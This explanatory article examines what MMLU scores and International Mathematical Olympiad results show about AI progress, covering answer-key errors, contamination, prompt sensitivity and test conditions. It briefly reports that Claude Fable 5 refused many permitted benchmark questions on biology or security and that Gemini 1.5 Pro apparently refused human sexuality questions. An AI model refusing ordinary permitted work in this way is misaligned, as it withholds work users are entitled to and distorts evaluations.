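# MMLU scores and Mathematical Olympiad results as measures of AI progress, and how the public understands them

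## What are MMLU and the IMO, and why are they used to track AI?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. They usually publish each model's score as the percentage of tasks it got right. Many of the best-known results come from two tests. Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam that researchers wrote for AI models in 2020. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959, and AI companies now use it to test their systems.

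As of December 2026, the leading models score too close to the maximum on MMLU for the test to distinguish them, and several AI systems scored full marks on the 2026 IMO problems. The scores still matter because companies, newspapers and policy papers have used them to describe AI progress for years.

### Two very different exams

MMLU is a test for language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, and a computer checks the model's choice against an answer key. The model's score, called its accuracy, is the share of questions it answered correctly. Blind guessing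 earns about 25%. Untrained people recruited online got 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert level at roughly 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses.

The IMO has six problems a year, each worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants must be under 20. Every problem requires a proof, a written argument that covers every case, so guessing doesn't help. People mark each proof. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), a report from the French news agency AFP, 666 contestants sat the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai and seven earned perfect scores.

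MMLU has thousands of short questions that cover many subjects in little depth, while the IMO has six problems that test one subject in depth. An MMLU score is based on 14,079 of its questions, so each one changes the result by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas each IMO problem is worth a sixth of the total. The IMO's problems are new every July, while students collected MMLU's questions from material that was already free on the internet.

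### Why people want one number

Developers want to know whether a new design beats the old one, and to be able to show it. For example, in 2022 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* presented Chinchilla, a language model from Google's laboratory DeepMind that was much smaller than its predecessor, Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 percentage points above Gopher. Readers could see from these scores that the smaller model did better on the test, even if they knew nothing about how either model worked.

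Investors have a similar need and less time. In July 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave that year's IMO problems to four AI models and reported on LinkedIn that each scored 42 out of 42. AFP quoted Das's conclusion that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math". Such results are also useful to journalists, because a perfect score in a famous contest fits in a headline and readers can understand it without following the mathematics.

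Governments also need measures of AI progress to help them decide when to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff revised, advises officials to tie their plans to concrete, observable signs of what AI can do, but not to look for one definitive benchmark. It recommends instead that evaluators outside the AI companies keep writing new tests, withhold some of the questions, and track performance on real tasks over time.

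People still want a single figure despite such advice. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines ten benchmarks into one "Intelligence Index". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

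A score on an index like that depends on the index's mix of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for an earlier model, gives that model 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index. Two months later, Artificial Analysis rated the same model level with one that scored 57. Artificial Analysis had probably changed the mix of tests in between, and a reader who compared the two numbers without knowing this would wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

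### How the way of asking changes a score

One sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues uses made-up units. If 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? Before giving this question to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, they showed it two other mathematics questions with the right answers filled in. A prompt that puts worked examples before the question is called a few-shot prompt. The examples let the model pick up what kind of answer the tester wants. For the full test, the researchers used up to five examples per subject. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% on the same questions without them.

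A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. A rise in score from 86% to 90% is four percentage points, which means about 4.7 percent more right answers.

GPT-3 had to answer the daps question with a letter straight away, and it correctly chose the option for 40. A person would first convert 42 baps to 70 yaps, then 70 yaps to 40 daps. When a model writes out steps like these before answering, they are called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This helps a great deal with problems that take several steps, such as olympiad proofs, which have many, but it helps little with recalling which country signed a treaty.

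### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU exists because earlier benchmarks saturated. In 2018 researchers released GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and within a year the top models had beaten the human score. Other researchers released the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, which lasted about another year. Hendrycks and colleagues meant MMLU to last, and called it "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". It did fairly well by the standards of the field. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and MMLU took more than three to go from GPT-3's 43.9% to a first score of 90%.

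Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The model may then repeat a memorized answer when the tester believes it is solving the problem. This is a risk for any test that is publicly available online, including MMLU. New IMO problems largely avoid it, at least in the weeks after the contest.

The effect is hard to measure, but results in OpenAI's September announcement suggest how large it could be. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may come from harder problems in the new set rather than memory. Astra led the earlier model on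 both versions, which is some evidence that the ranking was real even if the perfect score overstated Astra's ability.

### The headline scores, 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | MMLU | 43.9% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | MMLU | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | MMLU | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | MMLU | 90.0% |
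| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | IMO | 28 of 42 |
| July 2025 | One model each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | IMO | 35 of 42 |
| July 2026 | Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | IMO | 42 of 42 |

Accounts of MMLU usually begin with GPT-3, though it did not have the best score even in 2020. A much smaller model, UnifiedQA, reached 48.9% in the same set of experiments, after its developers had trained it on other collections of questions and answers. GPT-3 was interesting because of how it compared with its own smaller versions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested three of these, and all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. Only the largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored clearly above chance. Developers were then relying heavily on size to improve their models, and MMLU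 was a test on which size visibly raised scores. It also left room to measure further progress, since even the best model scored below 50%.

Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.0% drew attention because it was the first above the 89.8% estimate for human experts. The margin was 0.2 percentage points, and the estimate was partly guesswork. Google also used 32 chains of thought per question, whereas OpenAI had obtained GPT-4's 86.4% with a five-example prompt, so the 3.6-point difference between the scores isn't entirely due to the model.

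AI systems solved four IMO problems in 2024, five in 2025 and all six in 2026. The test conditions also changed. In 2024, Google's system took two to three days to solve its four problems, which amounted to a silver-medal score. The 2025 models reached gold level, but five human contestants beat them with perfect scores. AFP reports that in 2026 the organisers set a time limit for companies and gave them the problems only after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, said that any human help was banned during the test, and it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking. Its perfect score of 42 is therefore stronger evidence than the four perfect scores from Das, who ran the problems independently, although Das's results support the same conclusion.

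### Where the two tests stand in late 2026

Companies now rarely report MMLU scores when they announce their best models. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra cover dozens of benchmarks but not MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a long technical document released with the model, has no heading for MMLU in its capability chapter. The chapter does include GMMLU, a version of MMLU translated into other languages, under multilingual performance. MMLU's questions are used there to check whether the model works as well in other languages as it does in English.

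*Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, from the outside tester Artificial Analysis, lists the ten benchmarks behind the Google model's index score, and MMLU is not among them. Most of the ten are very different from a school exam. Several require the model to complete office or programming work, and another consists of research-level physics problems.

Some testers still use MMLU-Pro, a harder offshoot of MMLU. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* includes it, but Fable 5 refused many questions that touched on biology or computer security, so the testers gave the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. MMLU-Pro was among the benchmarks where this happened most, so its score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

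Scores on a similar exam make it fairly clear why a developer would drop a test as well known as MMLU. OpenAI still lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the six models in its table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 95.3% to 93.7%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model must carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands, Gemini scores 19.1% and Claude scores 55.8%. Someone choosing between the two for technical work would learn almost nothing from their GPQA Diamond scores and could easily pick the wrong one.

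Companies have also changed what they boast about. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by reporting that, during testing, the models settled two unanswered questions about black holes, designed three electronic devices that worked, and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, leads with professional work.

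The older scores still appear in news archives and forecasts, and they still shape many people's idea of what AI can do. What do they show about the systems that earned them, and how well does the public's picture of AI match what those systems can do?

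## What does a multiple-choice knowledge score measure?

An MMLU score is an average over thousands of questions, and it is easiest to understand by following one question from its source to the final percentage. In one question from the Professional Medicine subject, surgeons have removed a man's thyroid gland because of cancer and tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. Blood tests afterwards show low calcium, and the test-taker must choose the vessel whose damage explains this. Options A, B and C are branches of the costocervical trunk, the external carotid artery and the thyrocervical trunk, respectively. Option D is a vein that drains into the internal jugular.

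The answer is C. The parathyroids, four small glands next to the thyroid, keep blood calcium up, and most of their blood comes from an artery that branches off the thyrocervical trunk. A medical student has to know both facts and connect them, so the question mostly tests recall, with a step of reasoning.

### From practice exam to percentage

The thyroid question comes from free practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors must pass. The students who collected MMLU's questions for Hendrycks and colleagues also used practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (an admissions test for graduate schools) and questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects include marketing, astronomy, nutrition and moral disputes. Some appear at more than one level, such as high school psychology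 and professional psychology. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, plus five that serve as solved examples.

The tester gives the model a few-shot prompt. It starts with a line that introduces multiple-choice questions about professional medicine, followed by solved examples, the thyroid question, its options and the word "Answer:".

Hendrycks and colleagues read a model's answer from its probabilities, one of two common methods. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the tester can take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's answer. A model that gives C a probability of 99% gets the same credit as one that gives it 30%, provided the other letters are lower. With this method, the model also can't decline to answer.

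The other way is to let the model write out its working and have a program find the answer letter in it. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched the model's text for a phrase like "answer is (C)". If that failed, their program tried a second pattern, and if that failed too, it picked an option at random. A model that reasoned correctly but formatted its answer badly could therefore lose the mark.

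Whether a model writes out its working makes only a modest difference on MMLU. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, at 88.7% with written working and 87.2% without. Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B did worse with working, scoring 62.7% compared with 66.6% without. One would expect this of a test that mostly requires recall.

Finally, the tester averages the results, again in one of two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues counted every question equally. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) averaged within each subject first and then across subjects. MMLU's three law subjects have 1,763 questions in total, while electrical engineering has 145, so the two methods can give different scores. A model that gets 60% in law and 90% in everything else scores about 86% if every question counts equally and about 88% if every subject does.

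Either average can hide an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% in 2020, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, about the same as guessing. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could complete the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic but then wrote that (1 + 1) × 2 = 3.

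### Correcting for guesses

To correct a score for lucky guesses, suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

Corrected for guessing, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes (0.439 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 25%, and GPT-4o's 88.7% becomes about 85%. The raw score roughly doubled between the two models, while the corrected score more than tripled. Sánchez Salido and colleagues apply the same correction to their results, calling it Cohen's kappa, partly because some of their questions have three options and others four.

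The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, but it can be partial. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would score about 50%. Its corrected score would be about 33%, as if it knew a third of the answers, although it was sure of none. The corrected figure is best read as a score on a scale where random guessing averages zero, not as a count of known facts.

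### Who is the 90% expert?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU from how well people do on the real exams behind the questions, without giving MMLU itself to a group of experts. On the medical licensing exam, for example, a candidate at the 95th percentile (one who does better than 95% of the others) gets around 87%. Where the researchers couldn't find figures like this, they guessed.

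The resulting 89.8% isn't any real person's score, and probably no one could get it. The strong medical candidate didn't answer the questions on accounting, formal logic or US foreign policy. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% in 2023 therefore beat an imaginary panel with a different specialist for each subject. The panel's knowledge is much broader than any individual expert's, but the standard in each subject is fairly low, since many of the exams are for students and one candidate in twenty does better.

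The answer keys also differ. Official exams mark candidates with official keys, while models are marked with MMLU's key, which contains mistakes. The only people Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MMLU itself were the online workers who scored 34.5%, or about 13% after the correction for guessing.

### Mistakes in the answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the official answer matched it. More than 9% of the questions failed at least one of these checks. Because the sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, the researchers adjusted for subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

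Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions, including 33 where the official answer was wrong. One faulty question includes the suggestion that sending the American army to West Africa would prevent Ebola outbreaks.

Many errors look like copying accidents. In college chemistry, part of a question sometimes ended up as option A, and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the test-taker can't see. A formal logic question has two equivalent options, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, but only the first is scored as correct. Other questions leave out necessary context. The law questions, for instance, don't mention that their answers are based on American law.

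A good virologist would do badly on the virology section of MMLU because of its errors, and good models did too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions but 91% on those without errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first when the flawed questions were excluded. Gema and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors distort comparisons between models, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because only 43 questions without errors remained in the sample. The difference between first place at 93% and fifth place at 91% is a single question.

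Errors in the answer key can't explain some of the other changes. The score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the human sexuality questions rose from 37% to 94%, far more than removing bad questions could raise it. The model probably refused to answer many of the sexuality questions in the original test, or the software misread its replies.

The overall error rate is better supported, because Wang and colleagues found a similar rate when they built MMLU-Pro. Among the 8,051 MMLU questions they had kept as hard enough, their reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 unusable questions, about 9% in total. The rate is probably higher there than in the full test, because a question with a wrong official answer seems hard when models are marked wrong for answering it correctly.

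A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%. Errors in the answer key therefore matter little when comparing a model that scores 44% with one that scores 70%, but they matter a great deal when both models score near 90%.

### Answer order and prompt wording

Someone who knows the answer should pick it whether it is option A or option C. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of ten open models on the original MMLU and two versions with shuffled options. It reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct dropped from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Google's small Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%.

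The lower number is the share of questions that the model got right in both the original order and a shuffled one, not its score on the shuffled test. Guessing alone makes this share smaller than the original score. A model that guessed blindly would get 25% on the original test, but it would be right both times on only about 6% of questions.

According to the formula for guessing, a model that scores 80.3% knows 73.7% of the answers. If it makes a new guess on the rest each time, it will be right both times on 75.4% of the questions, which is almost exactly Llama's result. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 39.6%, and the observed figure was 38.0%. So most of the reported drop comes from lucky guesses that didn't repeat. The fit is worse for some models, such as Falcon-40B-Instruct (43.4% expected, 39.8% observed), and for those the order probably had a real effect.

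Experiments differ on how much rearranging the options affects scores. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, mostly moved scores by more than five percentage points. Models did best when the right answer was always option A, but no normal test is built that way. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options of medical questions changed the average scores of DeepSeek V3 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by less than one point.

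The effect of option order seems to be fading in newer and larger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gave eight reasoning models the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension with five options per question, and found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, ran most of its multiple-choice tests once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. Small models suffered more than large ones, but the order still affected some leading models. On one small dataset, the score of xAI's Grok 4 varied more when the order changed than when the same test was repeated.

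The wording of the prompt also affects the score. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that removing a marker from the end of the input lowered the model UnifiedQA's score by several points. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by four or five points between them, and in the worst case by 11. That was more than the gap between many rival models, which is a problem when companies compare scores obtained with different prompts.

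Ku tested three prompts on 1,037 older LSAT questions. One contained only the question, one added instructions to act as an expert instructor and eliminate each wrong option, and one required a single-letter answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively. A model that works through the problem before answering benefits less from a helpful prompt, though a score near 99% also leaves little room to improve.

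### Had the models already seen the questions?

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in GPT-3 in 2020. If it had memorised some subjects' questions, it should have scored higher on the subjects whose question text it predicted best, but they found no such link. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data. Even if GPT-4 answered all of those questions correctly from memory, that couldn't explain its 16.4-point lead over GPT-3.5.

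But searches of training data can miss paraphrases and translations, and other tests have produced more worrying results. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, far more often than expected by chance.

One remedy is to write a new test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, collected questions from more than a thousand websites, altered them, and kept 10,000 of them secret. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret questions. It is tempting to call the 14.6-point difference the effect of memorisation, but the researchers' own breakdown suggests that most of it has other causes:

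- GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the new questions before anyone altered them. The researchers had deliberately chosen harder questions than MMLU's, so much of this first drop of 8.2 points probably reflects difficulty.
- Rephrasing the questions cost another 1.2 points, and shuffling the options 0.7.
- The last 4.5 points came from replacing one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. This makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it.

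Rephrasing the questions is the clearest test of whether a model has memorised their wording, and it had a small effect. But the test used different questions from MMLU's, so it can't rule out memorisation of MMLU itself.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions, then write a second version of each that described things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 points on the indirect versions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the best of the six, fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the paraphrases.

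A drop of this size could mean substantial memorisation, but the experiment has serious weaknesses. It used so few questions that each answer changes a score by about a point. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, which suggests that either chance or the rewriting had a large effect. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing, but 98.7% on a recent LSAT in Ku's study. The software in this experiment probably failed to read most of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the averages include its results.

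Reddy M and Karmakar also report that 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions showed signs of memorisation. Many were counted because a model could supply a missing word from the question, which a good reader can often do without having seen the text. Better evidence comes from hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to write it. The models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a sequence, but it is hard to believe that the models guessed every option they reproduced, so they have very likely seen part of MMLU.

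Sánchez Salido and colleagues made a more drastic change, replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers" so that a model could no longer succeed by recognising the right answer. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

The researchers see this as a sign that models rely heavily on memory. But they ran the same experiment on an exam that had never been public, and the average loss there was still 50%. Models can't have memorised unpublished questions, so most of the drop must have another cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which means the model was avoiding the new option. As the researchers point out, "none of the others" is common in exams but rarely correct, and models may have learned this. The experiment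 does reveal a weakness, since a model with a firm grasp of the subject should be able to reject three wrong options, but it isn't a good measure of how many MMLU questions the model had seen.

### What MMLU-Pro changed

By 2024, leading models scored so close together on MMLU that Wang and colleagues rebuilt it. They ran eight small models on the original and removed the 5,886 of its 13,937 questions that more than four models got right. They added harder problems in science and mathematics, and had GPT-4 Turbo write six more wrong options per question. Human experts then checked the results. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, and most questions have ten options.

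Scores dropped sharply, from 88.7% on MMLU to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro for GPT-4o and from 86.5% to 63.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. Fewer lucky guesses explain only a little of the drop. Blind guessing earns about 10% with ten options, and correcting both of GPT-4o's scores for guessing still leaves a fall from 85% to about 70%. The questions themselves are harder, and they separate the models better. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from 2.2 points to 8.9.

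MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning more than MMLU does. Writing out its working raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. Experts reviewed 120 of its mistakes on MMLU-Pro and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. A model can therefore improve its MMLU-Pro score by getting better at working through problems, without learning any new facts.

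MMLU-Pro scores are less sensitive to the prompt than MMLU scores, typically varying by about two points, but they still depend on the order of the answers. In *ABCD* (2026), many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their published order, and even minor changes of position caused substantial drops. *ABCD* attributes this to a bias towards certain positions. Memorising the published test would produce the same pattern, and it is difficult to tell the two apart from the scores alone.

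### Is it only memorised recall?

People who say that MMLU measures only memorisation may mean that models memorise facts or that they memorise answers to the test. A model that has stored the fact that the thyrocervical trunk supplies the parathyroids can use it to answer any question on the subject, including one from a patient, whereas "thyroid question, answer C" is useful only for the test. A knowledge test is supposed to measure whether a model has learned the facts. If high scores came mainly from stored answers, they should fall sharply on questions that the models can't have seen.

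The table compares scores on two exams with scores on older, published questions. The first exam, UNED-Access 2024, was used by Sánchez Salido and colleagues and has 1,003 unpublished questions for university entrance in Spain. The second, Ku's main LSAT, dates from April 2025, after the training data of all eight models ended.

| Model | Published questions | Unseen questions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
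| GPT-4o | 84% (MMLU) | 85% (UNED-Access, in English) | Sánchez Salido and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% (MMLU) | 87% (UNED-Access, in English) | Sánchez Salido and colleagues |
| o3-mini | 89% (MMLU) | 92% (UNED-Access, in English) | Sánchez Salido and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% (older LSATs) | 98.7% (April 2025 LSAT) | Ku |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% (older LSATs) | 96.1% (April 2025 LSAT) | Ku |
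| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% (older LSATs) | 98.7% (April 2025 LSAT) | Ku |

Only one of the better models that Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested had a large drop in score from MMLU to the unpublished exam. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, scored 72% on MMLU and 60% on the exam in English. But it scored 77% on the same exam in the original Spanish, so unfamiliar questions can't explain the drop.

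Both comparisons have limits. University entrance questions are easier than MMLU's professional ones, so MMLU scores could be inflated by a few points even if models score the same on both. The April 2025 LSAT has only 77 questions. It also requires no legal knowledge, so Ku's results are better evidence that models can reason through unfamiliar questions than that they know medicine or history. When Ku switched off written reasoning, leading models lost up to eight points, mostly on the logic questions.

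*KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, tested for memorization by showing three leading models the first 35% of a question and asking them to continue it. The models rarely reproduced the rest, and telling them the name and year of the exam didn't clearly help. This is weak evidence that they hadn't memorized the questions, because they often didn't try to continue the text faithfully.

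The strongest reason to think that MMLU gains were mostly real is that they are consistent across tests. GPT-4o beat the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by 16.6 points on MMLU and by 15.2 on the secret questions that Zhao and colleagues collected. Both models scored much lower on the secret questions, but if GPT-4o had owed its lead to memorised MMLU answers, most of that lead should have disappeared. Contamination and quirks of format may add several points to an MMLU score, but the large rise since 2020 mainly reflects models that know more about more subjects and are better at applying that knowledge to exam questions.

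## What does an International Mathematical Olympiad score measure?

An IMO score is the sum of the marks for six problems, whereas an MMLU score averages thousands of answers. The IMO score therefore depends heavily on which problems are set. Two AI systems with the same IMO score may also have worked under very different conditions.

### How the contest works

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, an average of 90 minutes per problem. The IMO's *General Regulations* allow pens, rulers and compasses but no books, calculators or computers. Countries submit new problems confidentially, a committee draws up a shortlist, and the leaders of the national teams choose six from it. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest.

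Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, according to a marking scheme that gives set points for partial progress. The contestant's team leaders and the host country's markers, called coordinators, both read the solution and then meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to a vote of all the team leaders.

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written under the name vEnhance (2025), Chen describes marking a problem about a snail that must cross a grid with a hidden monster in almost every row. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that would guarantee a safe crossing. The marking scheme gave one point for the idea behind the easier case and one for the harder case. Most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7. Partial credit at the IMO is often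 this limited, so a 7 means that a contestant has proved the result, and a contestant who half understands a problem may get almost nothing.

### How one problem changes a medal

At most about half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The team leaders set the cut-offs after the marking. Gold required 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 30 would have won gold in two of those three years.

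The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) show how much can depend on one problem. Two members of the British team had identical marks on five of the six problems, with full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5, nothing on problem 3 and one point on problem 6. One of them also solved problem 2, scored 29 and won gold. The other got zero on problem 2, scored 22 and won bronze, one point short of silver.

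Google's 2024 result was just as close to a boundary. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), its systems solved four problems completely and failed on both combinatorics problems, which deal with counting and arranging objects. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. One of the problems they failed was the snail problem, and a student with the same four solutions and only the easier idea about the snail would have scored 29 points and won gold.

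An IMO score also depends on which problems are chosen that year. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) lists the subject of every IMO problem from 2000 to 2024, and the number in combinatorics varied from one to three a year. A system that could solve everything except combinatorics would have scored 35 on the 2023 problems and 21 on the 2020 problems, with no difference in ability.

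### The AI results and their conditions

Google's score of 28 in 2024, the two scores of 35 in 2025 and the perfect scores in 2026 came from quite different systems. The table shows the conditions for each.

| System | Form of the proofs | Time or length limit | Attempts | Markers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Formal language, after people translated the problems | Up to three days | Long computer search for each proof | Two eminent mathematicians | 28 |
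| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Ordinary mathematical prose | 4.5 hours per paper | Many lines of thought, one submission | IMO coordinators | 35 |
| Experimental model (OpenAI, 2025) | Ordinary mathematical prose | 4.5 hours per paper | One submission | Former IMO medallists | 35 |
| Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu), 2026 | Not reported | Limit set by the organisers | Not reported | IMO organisers | 42 |
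| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | Ordinary mathematical prose | 256,000 tokens per attempt | Four per problem, all marked | Three AI models, with human experts for one attempt per problem | 42 |

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that Lean accepts has no gaps, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system then searched through possible proof steps. While working on a hard problem, it also generated variations of that problem, solved them and trained itself on the results. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the research paper on AlphaProof, calls this problem-specific adaptation and says that the computation took several days.

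Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions, so there is little reason to doubt the score of 28 points. But the conditions were very different from those of a student, who has 90 minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, while the other problems took up to three days.

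By 2025, both Google and OpenAI were using language models that read the official problems and wrote ordinary proofs. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) says that Google's model finished within the contest's time limit. The model could explore several possible solutions in parallel and combine them before answering. Google had also given it good solutions to other mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching the IMO. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

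*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that a few extra words in a prompt can make a problem much easier, and that mentioning the number 6 in the prompt for problem 4 would have amounted to cheating. Google says the hints it gave its model were general, but the coordinators who marked its proofs could not check this. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, as saying that the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

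An IMO mark on an AI proof is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, but weak evidence of how the system found it. The rules were tighter in 2026, although AFP's source for the ban on human help during the test was Xiaohongshu itself.

### The gap in the 2025 problems

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the 2025 gold-medal scores were less of an advance on the 28 points of 2024 than they seemed. It bases this argument on ratings from MOHS, Chen's scale of problem difficulty.

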